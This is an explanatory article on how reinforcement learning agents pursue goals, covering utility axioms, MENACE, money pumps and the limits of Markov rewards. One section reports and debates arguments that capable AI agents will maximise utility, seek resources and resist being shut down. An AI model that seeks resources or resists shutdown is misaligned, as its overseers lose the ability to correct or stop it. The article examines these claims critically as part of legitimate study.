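# How agents learn to pursue goals from scored actions: utility, reward, and the results in chess, Go and language models

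## Acting toward a goal and being scored

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how an agent, meaning whatever chooses the actions, gets better at reaching a goal by acting, receiving a numerical score and acting again. Utility theory, an older body of work from economics, describes what it is to have a goal in the first place: a ranking of outcomes, orderly enough that numbers can stand in for it. A definition by the computer scientist John McCarthy brings the two together. "Intelligence is the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world," wrote McCarthy (2007), in *What is Artificial Intelligence?*

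The definition is centred on goals, but it covers only the computational part of achieving them, since strength and money also help people get what they want. McCarthy conceded that nobody could yet characterise in general which computational procedures should be called intelligent. He regarded intelligence as a collection of mechanisms, some understood and some not, so it makes little sense to ask whether a machine is intelligent, yes or no. Still, the definition leaves two workable problems, which are what exactly a goal is and what computation brings an agent closer to one.

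Economists start from a person's preferences between outcomes and between gambles, and derive numbers from them. If the preferences are consistent in a few specific ways, there is provably a utility function whose expected value ranks the gambles as the person does.

The second problem has a separate history that begins in 1898, when the psychologist Edward Thorndike shut cats in puzzle boxes with a latched door and food in view outside. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) reports that the first cat to escape the simplest box clawed and pushed at random for 160 seconds before it hit the latch by accident. By its 24th trial it pressed the latch within 6 seconds. The improvement was gradual, with no sudden insight. Thorndike concluded from such experiments that an animal becomes more likely to repeat a response in the same situation when satisfaction follows it,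 and less likely when discomfort follows. He called this the law of effect. The law refers only to a situation, a response and a consequence, so it applies whether or not the cat understands the latch.

From the early 1980s, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto helped turn trial-and-error learning of this kind into a mathematical theory. The economist's utility and the engineer's reward look alike, but Rawat points out that they come from different places. An economist treats utility as a fact about a person and tries to recover it from that person's choices, whereas an engineer writes the reward down and the algorithm maximises whatever the engineer wrote. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) observe that if rewards can capture every goal and McCarthy's definition is right, solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build artificial intelligence.

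### The vocabulary on one board position

Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) is small enough to show all the terms at once. In the position below it is noughts' turn.

| O | O | X |
|---|---|---|
|   | X |   |
|   | X | O |

Crosses threatens to complete the diagonal by taking the bottom-left corner. The agent is the player of noughts. The environment is everything the agent acts on and gets feedback from, which here means the board, the rules and the opponent. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook, counts anything the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment. That includes how the score is calculated, even if the agent knows the calculation exactly.

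The state is the description of the situation that the agent uses to choose an action, here the arrangement of marks. An action is a move to one of the three empty squares. A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. For example, "one third each" and "always block" are both policies. After each action, the environment returns a new state and a number called the reward. For board games, Sutton and Barto suggest a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw or any position before the end.

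The sum of rewards from a given moment on is the return. Nobody knows the return in advance, because it depends on what the opponent does, so the expected return is more useful. The value of a state, or of an action in a state, is the expected return from there under a given policy. Suppose the opponent picks at random between the two squares left after the agent's move, and the agent then fills the last one if the game is still going. Each of the agent's three possible moves leads to two equally likely games.

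| Noughts' move | The two possible results | Value | Value with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom left | draw, win | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Middle left | loss, win | 0 | −0.05 |
| Middle right | loss, draw | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The block is the best move. A policy that chooses among the three moves with equal probability has an expected return of 0 from this position, while a policy that always blocks has 0.5. Against a flawless opponent, the values would change to 0 for the block and −1 for the other two moves, because an action's value depends on everything that follows it, including the opponent's replies.

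The last column brings in the discount factor, written γ, a number between 0 and 1 by which each further step of delay multiplies a reward. If R₁ is the reward that arrives right after the present action, R₂ the one after that, and so on, the discounted return is

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

The first reward counts in full. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 on the third step is discounted twice, so it is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1 now. In the board position, the opponent can win with its next reply, while the agent needs one more move after that reply to win. Discounting therefore reduces the win to 0.9 but leaves the loss at −1, which puts the value of the middle-left move just below zero.

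Economists read the discount factor as a measure of how impatient a person is. In reinforcement learning, as Rawat notes, the engineer often picks it, partly to keep an endless sum of rewards finite. A reward of 1 on every step forever adds up to infinity without discounting, but to 10 with a discount factor γ of 0.9.

States, actions and rewards, together with the probabilities that connect them, make up a Markov decision process. Its core is a function p(s′, r | s, a), which gives the probability that the next state is s′ and the reward is r when the agent takes action a in state s. For the middle-left move above, p assigns one half to crosses taking the corner (reward −1, game over) and one half to crosses taking the other square (reward 0, corner still open). "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. Sutton and Barto describe this as a requirement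 on the state, which has to include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. In noughts and crosses the board alone is usually enough, since the order in which the marks were made doesn't matter. If the opponent grows careless after two wins in a row, however, the state also needs to include the recent results.

### A learner made of matchboxes

In the early 1960s Donald Michie built an agent of this kind out of matchboxes and coloured beads. He named it MENACE, for Matchbox Educable Noughts and Crosses Engine, and described how it works in *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning* (1963). MENACE always moves first, and it has one box for each position the first player can face, counting rotations and reflections as the same position. Michie counted 287 boxes, but *Menace*, a Chalkdust magazine article by a student who rebuilt the machine, gives 304.

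Each box holds beads whose colours stand for the possible moves. The operator takes the box that shows the current position, shakes it and tilts it forward, and the colour of the first bead to reach the front determines the machine's move. The box is the state, the colour is the action, and the mixture of beads is the policy. When the game is over, the operator adjusts every box used in it. After a win, the operator adds three extra beads of the colour that came out, and after a draw, one. After a loss, the operator removes the bead that came out.

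One box covers a position at the machine's second move, where symmetry reduces the seven free squares to four distinct moves. Michie put three beads each of white, black, amber and red in the box, one color for each move. In a hypothetical pair of games that reach this position, the machine draws a red bead in the first and wins, then draws a black bead in the second and loses.

| | White | Black | Amber | Red | Beads in the box |
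|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3 (25%) | 3 (25%) | 3 (25%) | 3 (25%) | 12 |
| After a win with red | 3 (20%) | 3 (20%) | 3 (20%) | 6 (40%) | 15 |
| After a loss with black | 3 (21.4%) | 2 (14.3%) | 3 (21.4%) | 6 (42.9%) | 14 |

The box illustrates the law of effect. One win raises red's probability from 25% to 40%. It rises slightly again after a game in which red was never played, because black's probability has fallen and the probabilities must add up to one. The box stores only a tendency to act, with no estimate of how often red wins, whereas other methods, such as Q-learning, keep an explicit estimate of what each action is worth.

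It is harder to tell which moves in a game deserve the credit or the blame. Chalkdust describes a game that the machine loses. The machine opens at the top middle, and the human takes the centre. The machine takes the top-left corner, and the human blocks at the top right, which also threatens a diagonal. The machine then plays the middle-left square instead of blocking, and the human completes the diagonal. Only the machine's third move was a blunder, but the operator takes a bead from the box for each of its three moves.

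Michie addressed this by putting more beads in the boxes for earlier moves, since he reasoned that the more recent a choice was, the more responsible it probably was for the result. The opening box starts with four beads of each colour, the boxes for the second move with three, those for the third with two and those for the fourth with one. In a fresh machine, the loss just described cuts the opening move's probability from 33.3% to 27.3%, the second move's from 25% to 18.2%, and that of the third move, the blunder, from 20% to 11.1%. The blunder is correctly penalised most, but only because it came late. If the second move had been the fatal one, the third would still have received the largest penalty.

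When a box holds few beads, a single game can also change the machine's choices more than the evidence justifies. The position in the previous section comes up at noughts' fourth move, so its box starts with one bead for each of the three moves. If the middle-left bead comes out and the machine loses, it can never choose that move there again. If the same bead comes out and the machine wins because the opponent replies badly, the move then has four of the six beads, and the machine will choose it two times in three, although the block is clearly better. The remedy is exploration, which means continuing to try actions that do not currently look best in order to learn about them, though this loses some games.

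Michie met the problem himself in a simulation of the machine on a Pegasus 2 computer, which played about one game a second. He changed the scheme so that each result multiplied the odds of the moves that led to it, with a smaller effect on earlier moves. With a multiplier of 2, a win changes a move's odds from 2:3 to 4:3, raising its probability from 40% to 57%. The machine did not reach faultless play in either of two runs against an opponent that moved at random. Michie thought this was almost certainly because the reinforcements were too strong. When both sides learned, they reached near-expert play after a few hundred games.

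What such a machine learns depends heavily on its opponent. Chalkdust reports that a version trained against random play afterwards made irrational moves, because the random opponent had often failed to block and each win had rewarded whatever moves came before it. Against a perfect player, the machine lost so often that some boxes ran out of beads, including the one for the empty board, which it needed to start a game. Adding beads to that box fixed the problem but slowed the learning.

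Michie also began to measure each result against a running average of past results instead of on a fixed scale, because a draw is good for a player who usually loses and bad for one who usually wins. Methods that adjust a policy directly still do something very similar.

### What a score leaves out

Most machine learning is supervised. The learner receives situations paired with correct responses, and training brings its own responses closer to them. Learning by imitation works the same way, with a skilled player's moves as the correct responses. The lecture notes *Evaluative Feedback Week #2* distinguish instructive feedback, which indicates the correct action regardless of what the learner did, from evaluative feedback, which depends entirely on the action taken.

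Suppose white is the right move in the four-colour matchbox, but the operator draws red. A teacher would point to white, and the operator could add white beads immediately. A lost game gives only a score of −1 for a sequence of moves that included red. The operator removes a red bead but learns nothing about white, black or amber. Red may even have been fine, with a later move losing the game. To compare the four moves by their scores, the machine has to play each of them, and play each many times if the opponent's play varies.

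A score gives a learner little information per game, so good examples are worth using where they exist. But scores are much easier to supply. A child who can recognise three in a row can train MENACE without knowing how to play well, whereas a machine that copies the child's moves would not be expected to play better than the child. A learner that works from scores can also discover moves that nobody showed it.

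Larger games have too many positions to give each one its own box. Rawat cites estimates of about 10⁴⁷ legal positions for chess and 10¹⁷¹ for Go. Go programs were still so weak in 2007 that McCarthy called it scandalous. Researchers therefore state the goal as a utility function, turn it into rewards, let the agent learn from the rewards what its actions are worth, and replace the boxes with a neural network. Finally, they check which goal the trained agent actually pursues. This approach first produced chess and Go programs, and the training of language models now draws on the same methods.

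## Writing a goal as a utility function

A ranking of outcomes is enough to tell which one a person would pick if they could have any of them for certain. But most actions lead to gambles, like the noughts-and-crosses move that left an even chance of a draw or a win. To choose between gambles, a person also has to weigh how much better one outcome is than another, which a ranking doesn't show. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this with four outcomes numbered 0, 2, 4 and 5, from least to most preferred. An even gamble between 2 and 4 averages 3, and an even gamble between 0 and 5 averages 2.5, so the first looks better. Replacing 5 with 10 keeps the outcomes in the same order but raises the second gamble's average to 5, so the second now looks better.

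In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern found conditions under which a person's preferences between lotteries give the outcomes numbers that can be averaged. A lottery is a set of possible outcomes, each with a probability. A sure outcome counts as a lottery with only one outcome.

### Four conditions and a theorem

Take a diner who likes curry best, pasta next and salad least. Write pA + (1 − p)C for the lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, usually called axioms, are these:

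1. Completeness: for any two lotteries A and B, the person prefers A, prefers B or is indifferent. The diner can compare curry with pasta, and can also compare pasta with a coin toss between curry and salad.
2. Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. A diner who ranks curry above pasta and pasta above salad also ranks curry above salad.
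3. Independence: mixing A and B with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which of them is better. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the kitchen has closed and every customer will get a sandwich. A diner who prefers curry to pasta should still order the curry.
4. Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some probability p makes pA + (1 − p)C exactly as good as B. Some gamble between curry and salad is worth the same to the diner as a certain plate of pasta.

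The theorem is that a person's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if there is a function u, which gives each outcome a number, such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. For a lottery L with outcomes o₁, o₂ and so on, and probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the expected utility is

U(L) = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + …

With a finite number of outcomes, the proof builds u directly. Completeness and transitivity put the outcomes in order, so there is a best one and a worst one, which get utilities of 1 and 0. By continuity, each outcome in between is exactly as good as some gamble between the best and the worst, and its utility is the probability of the best outcome in that gamble. By independence, the person can swap any prize in a lottery for its matching gamble without making the lottery better or worse. After all the swaps, the only prizes left are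 the best and worst outcomes, and the person prefers the lottery with the higher total chance of the best.

### Measuring utilities with gambles

The proof also shows how to measure utility. An interviewer sets the utility of curry at 1 and salad at 0, then offers the diner a choice between certain pasta and a gamble between curry and salad. The interviewer raises the chance of curry if the diner takes the pasta and lowers it if the diner takes the gamble. If the diner becomes indifferent when the chance of curry is 70%, pasta has a utility of 0.7. The diner should then prefer the pasta to a gamble with a 60% chance of curry, but prefer the gamble if the chance is 80%.

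The single answer also determines choices that the interviewer never asked about. For example, a lottery with a 20% chance of curry, a 50% chance of pasta and a 30% chance of salad has an expected utility of 0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.55. That makes it exactly as good as a 55% chance of curry and worse than getting pasta for certain.

The choice of 1 and 0 was arbitrary. If the interviewer had set curry at 5 and salad at 1, the same answer would have put pasta at 1 + 0.7 × 4 = 3.8. In general, au + b works as well as u for any positive a and any b, because it changes every expected utility in the same way and so keeps the lotteries in order. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way. The relative sizes of the gaps between utilities also stay the same. With either choice of numbers, the step from salad to pasta is 7/3 as large as the step from pasta to curry.

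Because the scale of a utility function is arbitrary, two people's utilities cannot be compared without further assumptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two travellers who rank three holidays the same way and give the same answers about gambles. Even so, one might love the top-ranked holiday while the other merely finds it the least bad.

Utility is also different from money. Someone with $1,000 in savings may refuse to stake it all on a 20% chance of $10,000, even though the gamble pays $2,000 on average. The refusal is consistent with the theorem if u($1,000) is greater than 0.2u($10,000) + 0.8u($0).

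The usual scores for a board game also imply an attitude to risk. Rewards of +1, 0 and −1 for a win, a draw and a loss become 1, 0.5 and 0 on the interviewer's scale, so a certain draw is worth exactly as much as an even chance of winning or losing. A player who needs only a draw to win a tournament would put the draw close to 1. Football leagues that award 3, 1 and 0 points put it at one third. (Dividing a utility among the steps of a long task takes a further condition.)

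Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, as they are for a fair die. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains that other theorists read them as a person's degrees of belief. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage showed how to recover both beliefs and utilities from the same preferences. Suppose a person can bet on either rain or dry weather tomorrow, for the same prize. If they choose rain, and care about the weather only because of the bet, they must think rain more likely. Savage derived a single set of probabilities and a utility function from six conditions on such choices, including one closely related to independence. His derivation requires the person to have preferences over some absurd options, such as an act that leads to a miserable wet stroll even if it doesn't rain.

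### Testing the conditions

Nobody disputes the proof, so anyone who thinks a reasonable person can make choices that don't maximize expected utility has to reject at least one of the conditions.

The best-known defence of transitivity is the money pump. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) describes a job candidate who holds contract A, a full professorship at $5,000. The dean also has contract B, an associate professorship at $5,500, and contract C, an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers A to B and B to C for the prestige, but prefers C to A because it pays much more. The dean charges $20 for each swap, first from A to C, then from C to B, then from B back to A. Each trade seems like an improvement to the candidate, who ends up with the original contract and $60 less.

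A candidate who knows about all three offers in advance can avoid the loss by stopping at C, because they can see that taking B would lead them to pay for A again. Gustafsson accepts this and rearranges the offers. The dean now asks for $20 at the start to let the candidate keep A. If the candidate refuses, the dean offers B in exchange for A, and if the candidate refuses that too, the dean offers C in exchange for A. A candidate with foresight reasons backwards from the last offer, where they would take C because they prefer it to A. At the second offer they are therefore choosing between B and C, and they would take B. So at the start they are choosing between paying $20 to keep A and ending up with B. If they prefer A to B by more than $20, they pay, even though they could have kept A for free by refusing every offer.

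Some philosophers still defend cyclic preferences. A buyer might prefer car A to B for its speed, B to C for its safety, and C to A for its beauty. John Broome replies that if the comparison really changes how good a car is for the buyer, the description of the car should include that, which removes the cycle. But redescribing the options this way can make almost any pattern of choice count as consistent.

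Independence is harder to defend, because many thoughtful people violate it. The French economist Maurice Allais published an example in 1953, and the version below uses the Stanford Encyclopedia's figures. The prize depends on which of 100 numbered tickets is drawn.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L₁ | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| L₂ | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| L₃ | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
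| L₄ | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer L₂ to L₁, because they would rather have a certain $2,400 than risk getting nothing. They also prefer L₃ to L₄, because they might get nothing either way and L₃ has the larger prize. No utility function allows both preferences. Set u($0) at 0. Preferring L₂ to L₁ means

u($2,400) > 0.33u($2,500) + 0.66u($2,400),

and subtracting 0.66u($2,400) from both sides leaves 0.34u($2,400) > 0.33u($2,500). Preferring L₃ to L₄ means 0.33u($2,500) > 0.34u($2,400), which is the opposite. The conflict with independence is visible in the table. Within each pair, tickets 35–100 give the same prize whichever lottery the person picks, so they should make no difference. Without that column, L₁ is the same as L₃ and L₂ is the same as L₄.

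Broome again answers by redescribing the outcomes. Getting nothing after turning down a certain $2,400 brings regret, so it is a worse outcome than the ordinary $0. For someone who otherwise values money dollar for dollar, L₁ is worth $2,409 on average, $9 more than L₂. The regret has a probability of 1%, so it has to be as bad as losing more than $900 to reverse the preference, which is believable for some people. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the worry that if outcomes may be redescribed freely, nobody's preferences can be shown to be inconsistent. The philosopher Lara Buchak keeps the original outcomes and weakens the condition. In Buchak's theory, the weight of a bad outcome depends on what else the lottery might have given, and a separate function describes how willing the person is to trade a chance of something good for a risk of something bad.

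Continuity fails if some outcome is infinitely bad. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) consider a disaster so bad that any chance of it makes a lottery worse than every safe one. Suppose an agent prefers safe option A to safe option B. It still prefers B to a gamble with a 99.9999% chance of A and disaster otherwise, and switches only when A is certain. No probability of A makes it indifferent between B and the gamble. In 1954 Melvin Hausner proved that preferences which meet the other three conditions still have expected utilities, but each utility may be a list of numbers. The agent compares the first numbers in the lists and moves to the next ones only to break ties, as a dictionary orders words.

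Almost every action carries some small chance of disaster, so an agent that puts safety before everything else in this way would give up any ordinary benefit to reduce that chance slightly. Even people who say that no sum of money could justify a risk of death will cross the street to pick up a $10 bill.

### Preferences with gaps

Completeness is probably the least convincing condition to demand of reasonable people. In 1962 the game theorist Robert Aumann developed a version of the theory without it. Bowling and colleagues distinguish a person who would be equally happy with an apple or a banana from one who has no preference between justice and mercy because they cannot compare the two.

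Adding a small bonus to one of two options can show whether a person is indifferent between them or has a gap in their preferences. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, gives the example of a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. An indifferent person would take the egg if it came with an extra dollar. Many people would still be unable to decide, which shows that they have a gap. They may pick one in the end, but having to choose doesn't make them indifferent. According to *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), the data that developers use to train AI systems on human preferences usually lack this distinction, because the people who compare answers must choose one and cannot mark them as incomparable.

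The usual mathematical treatment of incomplete preferences replaces the single utility function with a set of them, and the person prefers one lottery to another only if every function in the set agrees. As a result, a person can prefer a lottery to a certain outcome without preferring any of the lottery's prizes to that outcome. Suppose one function counts apples and another counts oranges. A coin toss between three apples and three oranges gives 1.5 of each fruit on average, so both functions favour it over one apple and one orange for certain. Yet the person prefers neither prize to the certain pair, since three apples include no orange and three oranges include no apple. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, proves that if preferences have gaps over a rich enough range of options, independence conflicts with the plausible principle that a lottery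 is better than another only if at least one of its prizes is better than some prize of the other. Giving up completeness is therefore a reason to doubt independence too.

### Must capable agents maximise utility?

Several writers on AI safety use these arguments about rationality to predict how machines will behave. They argue that an agent that violates the conditions will sometimes follow a strategy that is worse by its own standards than another available to it. A sufficiently advanced agent will not do that, they say, so it will behave as if it maximises expected utility. Many of them also infer that it will seek resources and resist being shut down. *Absolutist AI* (2023) lists Stephen Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky among those who have made such "coherence arguments", and calls their status unclear. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, restates the idea in terms of selection. An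 agent with cyclic preferences loses money as it trades, so competition may over time favour agents that behave like maximisers, even if nobody designed them that way.

Thornley objects that no theorem establishes the conclusion. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem connects the four conditions to a utility function, but it doesn't address exploitation, wasted money, or whether an agent will meet the conditions. The complete class theorem, also often cited in this debate, does concern strategies that are worse than an available alternative, but it assumes completeness and transitivity. The conclusion therefore depends on money-pump arguments, which rest on assumptions about how agents choose. Critics answered that Thornley defines "coherence theorem" too narrowly. That dispute is partly about a word, and the more important question is whether an agent with gaps in its preferences can be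 exploited.

The argument that it can starts with an agent swapping the egg for the album, which it may do because it doesn't prefer the egg. It then swaps the album for the egg minus one dollar, which it may also do because it doesn't prefer the album. It now has something worse than it started with. Thornley points out that its preferences never forced it to make either trade. It can protect itself by never choosing an option it considers worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up the egg, it refuses the egg minus one dollar and keeps the album. If it knows the offers in advance and its strict preferences are transitive, this policy never requires it to act against a preference.

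Gustafsson would reject the policy because his money-pump arguments assume that a choice should depend only on what the agent can still get. An agent that refuses the cheaper egg because of an earlier trade violates that assumption, and he argues that sticking to a plan in this way is irrational. But the prediction about machines also needs a reason why training or competition would remove the policy, and a machine that remembers what it turned down loses nothing by following it.

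Defenders can still claim a weaker result. An observer who sees the agent give up the egg and then refuse the cheaper egg could say that it prefers the album. In another sequence of offers, the same agent might keep the egg. Within each sequence, it behaves roughly as if it had picked one utility function at the start and kept to it. That may be close enough to maximisation to support some of the inferences about dangerous behaviour.

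Even so, the argument for completeness is much weaker than the argument against cycles, and Thornley notes that Gustafsson's money pumps for the other conditions assume completeness. Being consistent can also take a lot of computation. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that exact maximisation is intractable and that an agent with limited resources may do better without it. An agent with five possible actions at each of 20 steps has about 95 trillion action sequences to consider. If avoiding a rare money pump takes that much computation, the agent may be better off accepting an occasional small loss.

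### Describing choices and computing them

The theorem supports only the claim that a utility function can represent an agent's choices, so that the agent behaves as if it were maximising the function. It does not show that the agent contains such a function and uses it to decide. For example, a well-trained MENACE might make choices that fit utilities of 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss, but its boxes contain only beads, and nobody calculates an expected utility when drawing one.

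It is also too easy to represent behaviour with a utility function if there are no limits on what counts as an outcome. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) observes that expected utility can trivially describe any behaviour when it applies to whole histories of actions. The function can assign 1 to the history the agent actually produces and 0 to all others. The candidate who pays the dean $60 is then a perfect maximiser of a function that values exactly those three trades. The claim that an agent maximises utility is informative only if the observer fixes in advance which differences between outcomes the function may use, for instance by allowing it to depend only on the final contract and the money left.

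Behaviour alone also isn't enough to separate what an agent wants from what it believes. Someone who takes an umbrella may expect rain and dislike getting wet, or may expect sunshine and enjoy carrying umbrellas. Levine notes that many pairings of a goal and a model of the world fit the same behaviour, so nobody can recover both from it without further assumptions. But Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved that if an experimenter knows the agent's goal, and the agent keeps choosing well as the experimenter changes its environment, the experimenter can extract a causal model of that environment from the agent's choices. Their theorem doesn't establish whether anything inside the agent represents that model.

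The distinction matters most for prediction. If an agent consults a utility function, anyone who knows the function and the agent's beliefs can work out what it will choose among options it has never faced. If the function only summarises the agent's past choices, the process that produced them may produce choices the function doesn't predict when the options change. Utilities that researchers have fitted to language models' choices may fail to predict new choices for the same reason.

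## Turning a goal into rewards at each step

A utility function scores a whole outcome, such as a finished game. A reinforcement learning agent instead receives a reward after every step and tries to maximise its expected return. In 2004 Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which says that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be described as maximising the expected sum of the rewards an agent receives, where each reward is a single number.

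The hypothesis is too vague to prove or refute because it doesn't specify what counts as a goal. Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a set of preferences between lotteries over histories, where a history is the full sequence of what the agent observed and did. They then work out exactly which preferences a reward can express.

### From utilities to rewards

If the preferences meet the four utility axioms, every history has a utility, and the reward for a step can be defined as how much that step changes the utility of the history so far. If the empty history has a utility of 0, these changes add up to the utility of the whole history, so an agent that maximises the expected sum of rewards also maximises expected utility.

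Such a reward can depend on everything that happened earlier, whereas most reinforcement learning methods assume a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step. Suppose a robot looks after a houseplant that needs water exactly once. The utility is 1 if the robot has watered it exactly once and 0 otherwise. The first watering then earns 1, the second earns −1 and any later one earns 0. Whoever calculates the reward has to remember the earlier waterings, and a more complicated goal could require remembering the entire history.

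Bowling and colleagues show that a Markov reward requires a fifth condition, which they call temporal γ-indifference. Adding a step t to the start of two histories must multiply the difference between their utilities by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1. This factor may depend on t but must be the same for every pair of histories.

For example, a coin toss decides whether a tourist spends the afternoon in a museum, worth 10, or in a shopping centre, worth 2. The tourist must take a dull bus ride, worth −1, before one of the two, and can choose which.

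| Choice | Heads | Tails | Average if γ = 1 | Average if γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus before the museum | bus, museum | shopping centre | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| Bus before the shopping centre | museum | bus, shopping centre | 5.5 | 5.4 |

When γ is 1, the condition requires the tourist to be indifferent. The chance of a bus ride is one half either way, and it doesn't matter which afternoon the ride delays, even though the museum is much better. When γ is 0.9, a delay lowers the museum's value by 1 but the shopping centre's by only 0.2, so the tourist would rather delay the shopping. The tourist becomes indifferent again if the outcome with the bus ride has odds of 1 to 0.9 in each lottery.

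In symbols, the condition for any two histories g and h is

u(t·h) + γ(t)u(g) = u(t·g) + γ(t)u(h).

Now let g be the empty history, so that u(g) is 0 and t·g is just the single step t. If r(t) stands for the utility of that step, the equation becomes

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

By the Markov reward theorem, preferences meet all five conditions if and only if some reward r and discount γ give every history a utility in this way. Applying the equation repeatedly gives r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃) and so on. This is the discounted return with a discount factor that can vary from step to step. If the factor is always 1, the return is the plain sum of the rewards. A factor of 0 ends the task, because later rewards don't count.

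As with utilities, multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the agent's preferences unchanged. But adding a constant to every reward can change them, because longer histories collect the constant more often. Abel and Ho (2026) argue in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that rewards, such as a reward of 7, have meaning only through how they rank the agent's possible behaviours.

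The houseplant goal violates the fifth condition. Watering is better than waiting at the start but worse after an earlier watering, and multiplying a positive difference by a factor between 0 and 1 can't make it negative. The designer can fix this by including in each observation whether the soil is wet. Watering dry soil can then earn 1 and watering wet soil −1, without any memory of earlier steps. Bowling and colleagues also allow a designer to calculate the reward from things the agent can't observe, so a moisture sensor that only the designer can read would be enough.

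The theorem doesn't establish whether people's goals meet its conditions. Their choices often don't, as Allais's lotteries show. Bowling and colleagues answer that a goal differs from the behaviour of someone pursuing it, so a person can choose inconsistently and still have a consistent goal. This is fair for people who would correct their choices once they saw the inconsistency, but for anyone who would stand by them, the theorem implies that no Markov reward expresses the goal.

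### Goals that a single reward cannot express

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) used an example with two states and two actions to prove that some tasks have no Markov reward. In an everyday version, a commuter can walk or take the bus to work in the morning and home in the evening. They want some exercise but not too much, so they should walk exactly one way.

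Suppose the state records only whether it is morning or evening. A reward function then gives walking and the bus some value in the morning, M(walk) and M(bus), and some value in the evening, E(walk) and E(bus). Both good policies must have the highest possible value, V:

M(walk) + E(bus) = V and M(bus) + E(walk) = V.

The four numbers therefore add up to 2V. But the two bad policies, walking both ways and taking the bus both ways, use the same four numbers between them, so their values also add up to 2V. Neither can be above V, so both must equal V, which means the bad policies score as well as the good ones.

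Abel and colleagues give another example, in which an agent on a grid must keep moving in the same direction, whichever direction that is. An agent that knows only its current square can't tell which way it has been going. In both cases it helps to add the missing fact to the state, which is the morning's choice for the commuter and the last move for the agent on the grid. The designer can instead use more than one reward, as *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proposes. One reward could count the commuter's walks and another their bus rides, with at least one of each required.

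Abel and colleagues found such tasks in nearly every setting they tested. They generated random sets of acceptable policies, mostly for environments with four states and three actions. The share of sets with no suitable reward grew as the acceptable policies became more different from each other. Because the tasks were arbitrary and the environments tiny, these shares don't indicate how often the problem affects goals that people actually have.

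They also found an efficient algorithm for checking whether a task has a suitable reward. It calculates how often each acceptable policy visits each state, and does the same for policies that differ from an acceptable one by a single action. It then looks for rewards that give every acceptable policy a higher score than these neighbours, and either returns them or reports that none exist. The algorithm needs a full description of the environment. Even if a task has a suitable reward in each of two environments, there can be no single reward that works in both.

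If only one policy is acceptable, the designer can give a reward of 1 for every action it would take and 0 for any other, but this requires already knowing the policy. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks*, add that training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so a reward should also rank the imperfect policies correctly. By that stricter standard, they find that a single Markov reward cannot express most multi-objective, risk-sensitive, or modal goals.

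**Several objectives.** Suppose a relief agency has ten truckloads of food for two villages and wants the worse-off village to get as much as possible on average. Sending everything north gives the villages 10 and 0, sending everything south gives them 0 and 10, and an even split gives them 5 each. Skalse and Abate prove that if any single reward ranks the plans correctly, then so does a weighted sum of the separate rewards for each village. With weights of w and v, the three plans score 10w, 10v and 5w + 5v. The last score is the average of the other two, so it can't be higher than both, and no single reward can put the even split first.

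Under this goal, a coin toss between sending everything north and sending everything south counts as equal to the even split, because each village gets 5 on average, even though one village is certain to get nothing. The goal ranks the toss above both of its results, which expected utility can't do. If the agency cares instead about the smaller amount actually delivered each time, it can add the running totals to the state and give a reward whenever the smaller total rises. To pursue the original goal, the agent has to track the two expected totals separately and use an algorithm that increases the smaller one.

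Limits on averages cause a similar problem. Bowling and colleagues consider an autonomous taxi that has to balance safety, speed and energy use. Suppose its goal is to earn as much as it can while using no more than 5 units of energy on average.

| Plan | Earnings | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| A: drive slowly | 10 | 5 |
| B: drive fast | 20 | 8 |
| C: stay parked | 0 | 0 |

Plan A is better than plan B because B breaks the limit. But a coin toss between B and C uses 4 units on average and earns 10, while a coin toss between A and C earns only 5. Mixing each plan with C reverses the preference, which violates independence. A goal like this needs an algorithm that handles the limit separately from the reward, and the best policy may have to choose at random, as the taxi does here.

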